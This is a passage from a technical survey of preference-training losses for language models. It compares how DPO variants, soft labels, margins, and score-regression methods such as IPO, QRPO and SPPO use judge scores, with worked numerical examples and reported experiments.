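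Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the student worse. In each, both answers were probably much better than the student's own, and both became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the student was learning to avoid good answers, a harmful case of the likelihood displacement described earlier. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), training Qwen3-8B to prefer a 7B search model's answers to those of the 3B version lowered its score on a question-answering benchmark by 1.3 points, perhaps because the two search models had learned different skills.

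Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, extended the idea to reasoning. They kept the model that wrote the rejected solutions fixed and used stronger and stronger models for the chosen ones. Maths results barely changed, but results on science and code, which were not in the training data, kept improving. A judge graded each solution five times on several qualities. The average gap between chosen and rejected solutions widened from about 1 point to 2 on how well each step followed from the last. But the chosen solutions also got better, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gap or their quality was responsible.

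Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that quality matters more. If the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt come independently from distributions π_w and π_l, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to

π_ref · (π_w / π_l)^(1/β).

The ratio raises the probability of answers that are more common among chosen answers than among rejected ones. Changing the rejected answers where chosen answers rarely occur has little effect on the final policy, which may be why training on very bad ones helps so little. In the experiments, better chosen answers consistently improved the model, while varying the quality of rejected answers made little difference.

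This conflicts with Geng and colleagues' finding that the quality of the chosen answers stopped mattering much once it reached the student's own level. It fits better with Xiao and colleagues' results, where rejected answers scoring anywhere from μ − 2σ to μ worked about equally well. The formula also predicts that training will fail when the two distributions are nearly the same, because the ratio is then close to one everywhere.

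### Fresh answers and older data

On-policy answers, sampled from the current model, show what it gets wrong, but older data may contain good answers that it would never write. DICE mixes the two, taking half of the pairs in each round from the original preference data. The older pairs also add some contrast between answers, which becomes useful if the model's own answers grow more alike over repeated rounds.

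Pan and colleagues' formula suggests that using the model's own answers as the rejected ones may add less than expected. If the rejected answers come from the reference model and β is 1, π_ref and π_l cancel, and the best policy just imitates the chosen answers.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, found that answers from other models can make better rejected examples than the model's own. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on GPT-4o's solutions to programming problems. They then used DPO, with new GPT-4o solutions as the chosen answers and solutions that failed at least one test as the rejected ones. For the 14B model, they varied the share of rejected solutions that came from a 1B Llama model instead of the original 14B model. Accuracy rose from 59.73% when all the rejected solutions came from the 14B model to 63.28% when they all came from the 1B model.

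The small model's mistakes were less probable under the reference model. To test whether this mattered, Cai and colleagues picked the rejected solution from eight that came from the same source, passed the same share of tests and had similar lengths. When the source was a 1.5B model, rejecting less probable solutions gave 63.14% accuracy, compared with 61.88% for more probable ones. They think a probable mistake often shares too much with the correct solution. But for most model sizes, rejecting gibberish of the same length was little better than ordinary training on the chosen solutions.

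In these experiments, a stronger model wrote every chosen answer, and a program confirmed that every rejected one was wrong. A self-rewarding model has neither advantage, so the results may not apply to it. Cai and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that the effect of mixing on-policy and older pairs depends on the task.

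## Losses that use the score gap as a margin or a soft label

Developers can use the score gap in the loss while keeping DPO's logistic form. The gap can serve as a margin that the log-ratio gap has to exceed, as a probability that the chosen answer wins, or as a weight on the pair's loss. All three methods treat pair A, with its gap of 6, differently from pair B, with its gap of 0.2, but they differ in how far apart they push the two answers.

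### Adding a margin

The simplest change subtracts a number from βΔ_θ inside the logistic function. Viano and colleagues derive a loss of this kind, Ratings DPO (RDPO), by adding ratings to the objective that DPO starts from. Let r be the hidden reward behind the preference labels and s the rating of an answer. For one prompt, the policy should maximise the average of

r(x, y) + (β/β1) · s(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

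The same steps that led to DPO give the best policy:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β + s(x, y)/β1) / Z(x).

Solving for the hidden reward leaves the rating on the other side with a minus sign:

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − (β/β1) · s(x, y) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) cancels as before, and the loss for one pair is

−log σ(βΔ_θ − (β/β1)Δ_r).

Developers set the constant β1 higher the less they trust the ratings. The ratings dominate the loss when β1 is small and drop out when it is very large, which leaves DPO. Viano and colleagues chose β1 = 0.1, at which a one-point lead in rating multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-rated answer by e^10, or about 22,000. A smaller β1 made the method fragile when the researchers swapped some of the scores.

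With β/β1 = 1, the loss at the start of training is 6.00 for pair A and 0.80 for pair B, compared with 0.693 for both under DPO. The gradient weights are 0.998 for pair A and 0.55 for pair B. Pair A's weight is still 0.5 when βΔ_θ reaches 6, so training keeps widening the gap well after DPO would almost have stopped.

RDPO's derivation treats the labels and the ratings as separate sources of information. In a self-rewarding loop, the label only records which answer got the higher score, so RDPO would count the same evidence twice. If r and s are equal and β1 equals β, the two terms in the exponent add together, and the policy moves as far as it would under DPO's objective with half the β.

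### An offset on a logarithmic scale

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, had already proposed a margin, with a different justification. Suppose each answer's implicit reward comes with some random noise from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The chance that the chosen answer still comes out ahead is σ(βΔ_θ), the Bradley-Terry formula. The chance that it comes out ahead by more than some offset is σ(βΔ_θ − offset), and their method, ODPO, maximises that instead. The offset is

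α · f(Δ_r),

where f is any increasing function and α sets its strength. RDPO's margin is the case where f leaves the gap unchanged and α is β/β1.

Amini and colleagues mostly used the logarithm for f, with α = 1. Pair A then gets an offset of log 6 = 1.79, but pair B gets log 0.2 = −1.61, and a negative offset makes the loss easier to satisfy than DPO's. The starting gradient weights are 0.86 for pair A and 0.17 for pair B, so the loss initially pushes a little harder than DPO on the clear pair and much less on the close one.

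One experiment trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier that scored negative reviews from 0 to 0.5 and positive ones from 1.5 to 2. Two reviews with the same sentiment could differ by at most 0.5, which gave an offset of −0.69 or lower, while reviews with opposite sentiments got an offset between 0 and 0.69. The offset therefore lowered the required margin for pairs with close scores more than it raised the margin for pairs with clearly different scores.

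Amini and colleagues trained models at many values of β and picked out those with the best trade-off between positive sentiment and distance from the starting model. ODPO produced all of the best models with 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, and two thirds of them with 7,500. Models reached a positive-sentiment level of 0.8 at a KL divergence of about 0.4 when the offset was the logarithm of the score gap, compared with about 1 when it was the raw gap. On summaries of Reddit posts, where people had rated quality on a seven-point scale, ODPO won between 48% and 62% of direct comparisons with DPO, depending on how randomly the models sampled. With only 100 test prompts, most of those differences could be due to chance.

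### Turning the gap into a probability

A soft label replaces "the chosen answer won" with a probability p that it wins. The Bradley-Terry formula gives p = σ(Δ_r), or 0.998 for pair A and 0.55 for pair B. The loss then counts the pair partly in each direction:

−p · log σ(βΔ_θ) − (1 − p) · log σ(−βΔ_θ).

This is label smoothing with a different amount of smoothing for each pair. Researchers call it conservative DPO, or cDPO. Its gradient weight is p − σ(βΔ_θ), which reaches zero when the policy's implied preference equals the label. For pair B, that happens at βΔ_θ = 0.2. If training overshoots, the weight turns negative and the gradient update reduces Δ_θ.

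NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) introduced a version of this for a model with 340 billion parameters. A reward model had ranked most of the training pairs, and the developers noticed that some rejected answers were only slightly worse than the chosen ones. DPO widened those gaps as well, which meant teaching the model to avoid good answers. Their replacement, Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO), minimises

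KL(σ(ηΔ_r) ‖ σ(βΔ_θ)),

where each σ stands for a pair of probabilities, one for a win and one for a loss, and η sets the scale of the scores. This differs from the soft-label loss with p = σ(ηΔ_r) only by a term that does not depend on the policy, so the gradients are identical.

Viano and colleagues reverse the order of the two distributions when they describe RPO. Both versions have the same minimum, but they correct mistakes very differently. If the policy has pair A badly wrong, with βΔ_θ = −6, the gradient with respect to βΔ_θ has a size of 0.995 in NVIDIA's version and 0.03 with the distributions swapped. Training with the swapped version would barely correct one of the pairs that most needs it.

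NVIDIA first trained the model with DPO, then ran three rounds of RPO with η = 1, using the latest model as the reference each time.

| Benchmark | After DPO | RPO round 1 | RPO round 2 | RPO round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 88.5% | 91.1% | 91.8% | 92.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 67.1% | 70.7% | 68.3% | 73.2% |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 61.7% | 78.2% | 79.9% | 79.9% |

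Both the loss and the data changed between the stages. The RPO data had 300,000 pairs instead of 160,000 and a less strict filter on the chosen answers. NVIDIA does not report results for further DPO on the new data, so the large jump on IFEval may be due more to the data than to the score gaps.

### A soft label without a finite target

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses the same probabilities in another way. It replaces the probability of each answer with a weighted geometric average of both answers' probabilities, with p and 1 − p as the weights. After simplification, the loss is

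−log σ(β(2p − 1)Δ_θ).

At p = 1 this loss is DPO, and at p = 0.5 the pair has no effect. For pair B, 2p − 1 is about 0.1, so the starting gradient weight is 0.05, the same as with cDPO. At βΔ_θ = 0.2 the cDPO weight has fallen to zero, while the geometric version's has barely changed. At βΔ_θ = 6 it is still 0.035, more than ten times DPO's weight of 0.002. The geometric version therefore pushes close pairs apart gently, but keeps doing so for longer than DPO.

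The researchers trained a small Google model, PaLM 2-XS, with soft labels from a larger one, PaLM 2-L. They gave PaLM 2-L both answers and computed p from its probabilities for the tokens "(1)" and "(2)", averaging over both orders of the answers. Most labels in the standard datasets were above 0.95, so soft labels differed little from binary ones, and the researchers built new pairs with labels closer to 0.5. The table shows how often the trained models' answers beat those of PaLM 2-L or GPT-4.

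| Loss | Everyday plans, against PaLM 2-L | Everyday plans, against GPT-4 | Helpful conversation, against PaLM 2-L | Reddit summaries, against PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 83.2% | 66.2% | 86.2% | 16.9% |
| cDPO | 76.0% | 35.7% | 83.3% | 17.2% |
| Geometric averaging | 85.5% | 72.4% | 88.9% | 19.3% |

PaLM 2-L also judged these comparisons, so part of the gain could come from fitting its preferences more closely. Surprisingly, cDPO did worse than binary labels on three of the four measures, even though it has the finite target recommended on theoretical grounds. It was also the best of the three losses at predicting which of two answers PaLM 2-L would prefer.

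A toy problem with 100 possible actions suggests why. The training data had a peak among low-reward actions. cDPO learned the rewards accurately, but its policy still had its highest probability at that peak, so a model that always picks its most likely output would still choose a low-reward action. DPO and geometric averaging exaggerated the rewards enough to move the peak. cDPO correctly balanced reward against closeness to the reference model, but that balance kept the policy too close to the reference. A smaller β would also move the policy further, since the target for Δ_θ is Δ_r/β, and that might recover some of the difference.

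### Multiplying the loss

A weight leaves the inside of the logistic function alone and multiplies the pair's whole loss. The voting method of Prasad and colleagues did this with the difference in votes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, use

1 + λ · Δ_r / (average gap in the batch).

The experiments apply the method to route planning and knapsack packing, not to language models. These problems suit the method because a program can compute the exact value of every solution. In a batch of only pairs A and B, the average gap would be 3.1, and with λ = 1 the weights would be 2.94 for A and 1.06 for B.

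Multiplying a pair's loss by a positive weight does not move the minimum of that loss, but it does change how much the pair influences the model when it conflicts with other pairs.

Zhang and colleagues also tried adding the unweighted loss for the opposite order, which gives each pair a finite target. If w is the part of the weight that depends on the score gap, the total loss is lowest where the policy's scaled log-probability gap equals log(1 + w), which is 1.08 for pair A and 0.06 for pair B. In effect, the weight acts as a soft label of 0.75 for pair A and 0.52 for pair B.

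### How far each loss pushes a pair apart

The table assumes that the label always marks the same answer as chosen. "None" means that the loss keeps falling however large βΔ_θ becomes.

| Loss | Starting gradient weight, A | Starting gradient weight, B | Target for βΔ_θ, A | Target for βΔ_θ, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.5 | none | none |
| Margin, β/β1 = 1 | 0.998 | 0.55 | none | none |
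| Weight, λ = 1 | 1.47 | 0.53 | none | none |
| Geometric averaging | 0.498 | 0.05 | none | none |
| Soft label (cDPO, RPO) | 0.498 | 0.05 | 6 | 0.2 |

*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes several of these methods as ways of bringing βΔ_θ close to a target. The target is infinite for DPO and 0.5 for every pair in IPO. With a soft label, it depends on the scores.

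A margin sets a minimum for βΔ_θ rather than a target. Once βΔ_θ passes the margin, the loss keeps falling as βΔ_θ grows, as DPO's loss does past zero. The margin does control the spacing between pairs. If training stops when pairs A and B have the same gradient weight, βΔ_θ will be 5.8 larger for A than for B, which is exactly the difference between their score gaps. Early stopping can therefore leave strong and weak preferences sensibly ranked, even though the loss itself has no minimum.

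The margin loss also has a finite target when raters disagree. If 55% of raters prefer the first answer in pair B, the average loss is lowest at βΔ_θ = 0.4, where 0.2 comes from the labels and 0.2 from the ratings. But an automatic judge usually supplies only one label per pair, and if that label is derived from the scores, it always agrees with them, so there is no disagreement to make the target finite.

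Errors in the score carry over to the finite target. If a judge wrongly gives 9 to a false answer and 3 to a true one, the soft label is 0.998 in favour of the false answer, and training aims for a gap of 6 in the wrong direction. Soft labels keep training from exaggerating small score differences, but they do little to prevent harm from large scoring mistakes.

### Why the units of the score matter

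If a judge marks out of 100 instead of out of ten, the margins and soft labels for the same pairs can change a lot, while the binary labels stay the same.

| Scale of the scores | Gap A | Gap B | Soft label A | Soft label B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.505 |
| 0 to 10 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.998 | 0.55 |
| 0 to 100 | 60 | 2 | 1.000 | 0.88 |

On the smallest scale, even pair A looks fairly close. On the largest, pair B looks like a clear win, and a margin of 60 would keep pair A's gradient at nearly full strength throughout training. The constants η, α and β/β1 convert points into units of preference. A developer who leaves them at 1 assumes that when two responses differ by one point, 73% of raters would prefer the higher-scored one.

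A small set of human comparisons could give a better value for η. If people prefer the higher-scoring answer 60% of the time when the gap is one point, η should be about 0.4. Tuning β instead is not enough, because β changes how far the policy moves to reach a given preference but not the soft label, which depends only on η and the scores.

Zhang and colleagues divide by the average gap, so the weights don't depend on the scale of the scores. The drawback is that when a whole batch consists of near-ties, its widest gap gets as much weight as the widest gap in a batch of large gaps.

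### Learning what "slightly better" means

Human annotators often record the strength of a preference in words, which developers then have to turn into numbers. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways developers have done this when training reward models, and these match the three kinds of loss above.

| Label | Margin (Llama 2) | Soft label |
|---|---|---|
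| Significantly better | 3 | 0.95 |
| Better | 2 | 0.85 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 0.75 |
| Negligibly better | 0 | 0.65 |

The third way, from the developers of the HelpSteer2 dataset, multiplies the loss by 3, 2 or 1. All of these numbers are guesses and must be guessed again for a new set of labels.

Afsharrad and colleagues learn the numbers from the data instead. They place thresholds along the line of possible reward differences, so that each label covers a stretch of it. The probability of a label is

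σ(upper threshold − d) − σ(lower threshold − d),

where d is the first answer's reward minus the second's. Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with matching negative ones for when the second answer is better. For a pair with d = 2, the model gives a 35% chance to "better", 27% to "significantly better" and 20% to "slightly better". Training adjusts the rewards and the thresholds together to make the annotators' labels as likely as possible.

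With the thresholds fixed, the loss for a middle label is lowest at a finite value of d. For "better", which covers 1.5 to 3, that value is the midpoint, 2.25. "Significantly better" has no upper threshold, so its loss keeps falling as d grows. If the thresholds are learned, they can grow without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair falls in the interval for its label, multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. They add a penalty on large thresholds to prevent this growth.

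They trained reward models from three language models on two datasets with seven-level labels, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The version with symmetric thresholds had the highest average on RewardBench in three of the six combinations of model and dataset. Among the hand-set methods, the weight scored highest in three combinations, the soft label in two and the margin in one, so the results give no general reason to prefer one of them.

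The learned thresholds were better at predicting how strong a preference was. On 448 test pairs, the model predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time, compared with at most 16.1% for hand-set models whose thresholds the researchers fitted afterwards. Moving labels by one level throughout the training data hardly affected the RewardBench results, because the thresholds could shift to compensate. Afsharrad and colleagues tested only reward models and leave a DPO version to future work.

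### Soft preferences over a whole group of answers

A soft label can also cover more than two answers. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a small model produce such labels for itself. A stronger model writes one answer to each prompt. The small model writes several of its own and scores each with the stronger model's answer in view. It also scores the stronger model's answer, as a benchmark.

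Let d be an answer's score minus the benchmark score. The answer's share of the soft label is proportional to

σ(γd) · exp(d/τ),

where γ and τ control how sharply the shares favour high scores. Suppose the benchmark scores 9 and three sampled answers score 9, 8 and 6. With γ = 1 and τ = 1.2, their shares are about 81%, 19% and 1%. If q is the policy's probability for each answer, rescaled so that the group adds up to one, training minimises KL(shares ‖ q), along with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The group term has a finite target, since it reaches its minimum when q equals the shares.

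Sun and colleagues describe a similar loss for several answers, but they compare the scores with implicit rewards, which measure change from the reference model, while Kou and colleagues use raw probabilities. A long answer usually has a far smaller probability than a short one, so their loss may require very large changes when the better answer is also the longer one.

The most useful comparison is between the soft labels and DPO on pairs built from the model's own scores. Kou and colleagues tested both methods on six tasks in writing, mathematics and questions about images, with two small models per task. They used a large Qwen model to judge the answers against GPT-4o's, and reported win rates with and without a correction for length. The soft labels gave the higher win rate in 23 of the 24 comparisons, though the median lead was only two percentage points. Some of that lead may not come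 from the soft labels, because that method also trains on whole groups while DPO trains on pairs.

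## Losses that fit the score itself

Soft-label training converts a score gap into a probability and uses that as the target. Developers can also skip the conversion and treat preference training as regression, fitting the policy's implicit rewards to the scores themselves. These regression losses usually have a finite minimum, which DPO lacks. However, the size of the scores matters a great deal, and a loss for single answers has to account for the normalising constant Z(x), which cancels in DPO.

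### Fitting the gap between two scores

In the reward formula behind DPO, the term β log Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt. Subtracting one answer's formula from another's therefore cancels it and leaves Δ_r = βΔ_θ. DPO passes this difference through the logistic function because it has only labels to fit. With scores, training can penalise the mismatch directly:

(βΔ_θ − Δ_r)².

Fisch and colleagues call this reward model distillation, because it transfers a reward model's scores into the policy. They prove that if the training pairs cover every possible answer, the policy that minimises this loss also maximises the KL-penalised objective of RLHF. The proof requires finite scores but does not rely on the Bradley-Terry model. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to them.

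The loss needs two answers and their scores, but no label. Swapping the answers changes the sign of both Δ_θ and Δ_r, so the square stays the same. Developers can generate as many pairs as they like, score them once in advance and then train much as they would with DPO. The reward model can be far larger than the policy because it isn't used after scoring.

*REBEL* (2024) applies the same squared error in rounds, collecting new answers each time and using the latest policy as the reference. Training only requires reducing this error, without the extra networks and limits on update size that reinforcement learning often needs to stay stable.

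A policy trained by regression on a reward model's scores also learns the model's mistakes. Fisch and colleagues therefore propose a version that uses several reward models, for example ones trained on data that favours long answers to different degrees. For each batch, the loss uses the reward model that the policy already fits best and adds a penalty, γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), for moving away from the reference policy. In the exact version of the problem, each reward model has its own best policy, and the method picks the one closest to the reference. They prove that this policy achieves the largest improvement over the reference under the least favourable reward model.

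### IPO's constant target

IPO is also a regression on pairs, but it uses labels instead of scores:

(Δ_θ − 1/(2β))².

Δ_θ is a difference of natural logarithms, so it is measured in nats. One nat is a factor of e, or about 2.7. With β = 0.1, the target is 5 nats for every pair.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derived this loss by replacing the Bradley-Terry score with the probability that an answer beats an opponent. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the difference between two answers' values stays finite even if raters always prefer the same one.

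The ½ in IPO's target comes from counting each labelled pair in both orders. The label is 1 in one order and 0 in the other, which gives Δ_θ targets of 1/β and 0, and the average squared error is lowest halfway between them, at 1/(2β). Fisch and colleagues describe IPO as gap regression with a score of 1 for the chosen answer and 0 for the rejected one. Their version has a target of 1/β, so the two differ only by a factor of two in β.

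As with DPO, the target reflects the strength of a preference only if a pair has several labels. If a share p of raters prefers the first answer, the average IPO loss is lowest at (2p − 1)/(2β), which is 0.5 nats for pair B, where p is 0.55, and almost 5 nats for pair A.

### Sixty nats for one pair, two for the other

Gap regression sets very different targets for the same two pairs. The table again uses β = 0.1.

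| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap Δ_r | 6 | 0.2 |
| Target for Δ_θ | 60 nats | 2 nats |
| Change in the ratio of the two probabilities | about 10²⁶ | 7.4 |
| Loss at the start | 36 | 0.04 |
| Size of the gradient with respect to βΔ_θ at the start | 12 | 0.4 |

A change of 60 nats is more reasonable for long answers, since it comes to 0.2 nats per token over 300 tokens, but it is extreme for short ones. If the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.3, that answer's log-probability can rise by at most 1.2 nats, so the log-probability of the rejected answer would have to fall by at least 58.8. Nearly all of the training would go into making the rejected answer less likely, without controlling which other answers gain the probability it loses.

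With squared error, a few pairs can also dominate the loss and gradient. In a batch with one pair like A and nine like B, pair A accounts for 99% of the initial loss and 77% of the summed gradient sizes. Under DPO it would account for 10% of each. If pair A's large gap is a grading mistake, that mistake largely determines the update.

Dividing all the scores by ten reduces the targets to 6 and 0.2 nats. Raising β to 1 instead gives the same targets, because the loss equals β²(Δ_θ − Δ_r/β)², which is minimized when Δ_θ equals the ratio of the score gap to β. With soft labels, by contrast, the scale of the scores and β have separate effects.

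Neither change helps with outliers, since pair A's gap is still thirty times pair B's. Reducing their influence requires a nonlinear change, such as capping large gaps, using a loss that grows more slowly than the square, or replacing scores with ranks. *REBEL* lists losses other than squared loss among its open questions.

### Adding scores to a dataset of labels

Many datasets have a label for every pair but scores for only some of them. RDPO, the margin method from the previous section, can't use the unscored pairs because the score gap is a term inside its logistic function. For such datasets, Viano and colleagues propose ML-RDPO, which treats the label and the score gap as two separate measurements of the same hidden difference in quality.

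They assume that the label follows the Bradley-Terry model, and that the measured score gap follows a normal distribution around the true gap with variance V. They also assume that the errors in the two measurements are independent. The joint probability is then a product, and its negative logarithm is a sum:

−log σ(βΔ_θ) + (Δ_r − βΔ_θ)²/(2V).

The first term is the DPO loss and the second is gap regression, weighted by how much the developer trusts the scores. The first term uses only labels and the second uses only scores, so the labeled pairs and the scored pairs can come from different prompts.

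When a pair has both a score and a label, the loss is lowest when βΔ_θ is slightly above the score gap. With V = 1, the best value of βΔ_θ is 6.002 for pair A and 0.56 for pair B, so the label adds almost nothing to pair A's wide gap but more than doubles pair B's narrow one. With V = 0.1, pair B's value falls to 0.24. For a pair with only a label, the loss still has no minimum at any finite βΔ_θ. If the label only records which answer scored higher, the loss counts the same evidence twice, as RDPO does.

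Viano and colleagues also show why scores can speed up learning. Known guarantees for methods that use only labels get exponentially worse as the range of rewards grows, and accurate ratings remove this exponential term. Labels give little information about the size of a wide reward gap. Raters would choose the better answer 99.8% of the time at a gap of 6 and 99.97% of the time at a gap of 8, so it takes thousands of labels to distinguish the two, while an accurate rating measures the gap directly.

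RIPO, from the same paper, adds the ratings to IPO instead, with the same constant β1 as RDPO:

(βΔ_θ − (β/β1)Δ_r − ½)².

With β/β1 = 1, the targets for βΔ_θ are 6.5 and 0.7. RIPO needs a label and a score gap for every pair, and it pushes two answers apart by ½ even if their scores are equal.

### Fitting one answer at a time

All of these methods need pairs, although a judge or a test suite can score a single answer. Using single answers would also recover the overall level of quality that score gaps leave out. The reward formula for one answer is

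β log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = r(x, y) − β log Z(x),

and there is nothing to cancel the last term.

Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over answers from the reference model, so it depends only on how their scores are distributed. Estimating it from samples works badly because rare, very high scores dominate the average. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that if scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and β is 0.1, a usable estimate requires more than 10⁴⁰ samples per prompt. In that case, most of the average comes from answers with scores about ten standard deviations above the mean, which are too rare to sample in practice. An earlier method, DRO, trained a second network to predict Z(x), which made training more complicated.

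Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) changes the score so that the constant is known in advance. It replaces each score with a rank q, the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher. If ties are rare, 30% of the reference model's answers have a rank of 0.3 or less, 60% have a rank of 0.6 or less, and so on. The ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, whatever the original scores looked like. The average of exp(q/β) is therefore a simple integral:

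Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

The loss for one answer is

(q − β log Z − β log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)))².

Suppose the reference model gives ten answers to a prompt, with scores of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6.5, 6.9, 7.5, 8 and 9.5. With β = 0.1, β log Z is 0.77. Pairs A and B both contain answers to this prompt.

| Answer | Score | Rank | Target for the log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, chosen | 9 | 0.9 | +1.3 nats |
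| A, rejected | 3 | 0.2 | −5.7 nats |
| B, chosen | 7.0 | 0.7 | −0.7 nats |
| B, rejected | 6.8 | 0.6 | −1.7 nats |

The gaps are now 7 nats and 1 nat instead of 60 and 2. Both answers in pair B become less likely, because neither ranks above 0.77. If they had scored 2.0 and 1.8, their targets would be −6.7 and −7.7 nats. Gap regression would treat pair B the same way with either set of scores.

The largest possible target is 2.3 nats, so no answer should become more than about ten times as likely. Matrenok and colleagues note that the optimum resembles sampling 1/β + 1 answers (11 when β = 0.1) and keeping the best.

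The threshold also means that training on the model's own answers mostly lowers their probabilities. Only the top 23% have a positive target when β is 0.1, and only the top 5% when it is 0.01. Matrenok and colleagues checked this on a preference dataset where the chosen answers had an average rank of about 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. With β = 0.1, chosen answers became more likely and rejected ones less likely, but with β at 0.01 or below, both became less likely, as expected from the higher threshold. Very small values of β gave fast early gains but sometimes a sharp decline later, which they attribute to the probability drifting in directions that the loss doesn't control. They suggest several rounds with a larger β instead. For a fixed reward, N rounds that each start from the previous round's policy have the same optimum as one round with β/N.

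QRPO needs a scored answer and some scored reference answers for the same prompt. Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 reference answers. When the training answers came from a stronger model, one to three were enough because most of those training answers ranked near the top. When the training answers came from the reference model itself, more reference answers kept improving the results. With ten reference answers, the rank of a middling answer has a standard error of 0.16, which becomes 1.6 nats when divided by β = 0.1.

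The formula for Z fails when many scores tie, as they do with a judge that gives whole points from 0 to 5. Take a pass-or-fail test that 30% of the reference model's answers pass. A failed answer has a rank of 0.7 and a passing one has a rank of 1. The standard formula would make passing answers ten times as likely, giving them a total probability of 300%. Matrenok and colleagues therefore derive a version that estimates how often each score occurs:

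Z ≈ 0.7 · exp(0.7/β) + 0.3 · exp(1/β).

With β = 0.1, this gives targets of +1.1 nats for a pass and −1.9 for a failure, and the probabilities add up to 100% again. They recommend this version when there are fewer than about ten possible scores.

Ranks also discard the distances between scores. If nearly all reference answers score between 6.8 and 7.0, a difference of 0.2 can move an answer from near the lowest rank to near the highest. Matrenok and colleagues allow a function f to reshape the ranks, with Z becoming the integral of exp(f(t)/β), but they leave open which shape suits which task. The ranks also become less informative if the policy improves so much that it beats nearly every reference answer. Updating the reference model should help.

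### Fitting a group of answers around their mean

Kimi Team trained Kimi K2 with a simpler substitute for the constant. The previous policy, π_old, writes several answers to a prompt, and each one gets a score r from a mechanical check or, for subjective tasks, from the model's own critic. With r̄ for the average score in the group, the loss is the average over the answers of

(r − r̄ − τ log(π_θ(y | x) / π_old(y | x)))².

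This is the single-answer regression with τ in place of β and r̄ in place of τ log Z. The *Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* (2025), where the loss first appeared, justifies using the mean score r̄ by noting that τ log Z approaches the expected score as τ becomes very large, when the difference is about the variance of the scores divided by 2τ. The gradient resembles that of ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes answers with above-average scores more likely, with an added term from a squared penalty on the log ratio.

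The mean is a poor approximation of τ log Z when τ is small. If a quarter of the answers pass a test and τ is 0.1, τ log Z is 0.86 but the mean is 0.25. Using the mean gives targets of +7.5 nats for a correct answer and −2.5 for a wrong one. No policy can reach both, because correct answers already hold 25% of the probability and can become at most four times as likely on average, an increase of 1.4 nats.

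Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, worked out where the minimum actually lies. They found that the loss optimises a slightly different objective exactly:

average of r − τ · KL(π ‖ π_old) − (λ/2τ) · χ²(π ‖ π_old).

The new term, χ², is the average of (π/π_old − 1)² over answers from the old policy, and it heavily penalises large increases in probability. The scores determine λ, so developers don't choose it. For pass-or-fail scores with a pass rate of p, the weight λ/2τ approaches p(1 − p)/2 as τ shrinks, so some restraint remains even when the KL penalty is almost zero. With τ = 0.1, the formula gives these results for one full update.

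| Correct answers before | After, with the exact constant | After, with the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 26% |
| 25% | 99.99% | 95% |
| 50% | 99.995% | 99.7% |

Using the mean in place of the exact constant, τ log Z, makes updates much more conservative when correct answers are rare, which is also when the constant is hardest to estimate. If 1% of answers are correct, 85% of groups of 16 contain no correct answer. In those groups both estimates are 0, but the true value of τ log Z is 0.54 and the true mean is 0.01. Xu and colleagues found that training with the estimated constant was highly unstable and could collapse even with a much larger τ.

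If every answer in a group gets the same score, r − r̄ is zero and the loss only pulls the policy back towards π_old. The loss also compares each answer's score with the group's average, so a mediocre answer in a weak group becomes more likely. If the loss also subtracted the group's average log ratio, it would become gap regression over all the pairs in the group.

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), which Wu, Sun and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses an estimated probability of winning as the score. The current policy π_t writes several answers, and a small separate model compares them with one another. For each answer, the loss is

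(log(π_θ(y | x) / π_t(y | x)) − η(P(y beats π_t) − ½))²,

where P is the answer's average chance of beating another answer from the same policy and η sets the size of the update. With η = 10, an answer that wins 80% of the time has a target of +3 nats.

The ½ is again a mean that replaces the normalising constant, since a policy playing against itself wins exactly half the time. SPPO is therefore Kimi Team's loss with win probabilities as scores and τ = 1/η, and Xu and colleagues' analysis also applies to it. No target can exceed η/2, which limits the effect of outliers. Win probabilities can also represent preference cycles, which the Bradley-Terry model cannot. If the policy gives three answers in a cycle equal probability, each has a win rate of ½ and the policy does not change.

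### Contrasting several scored answers

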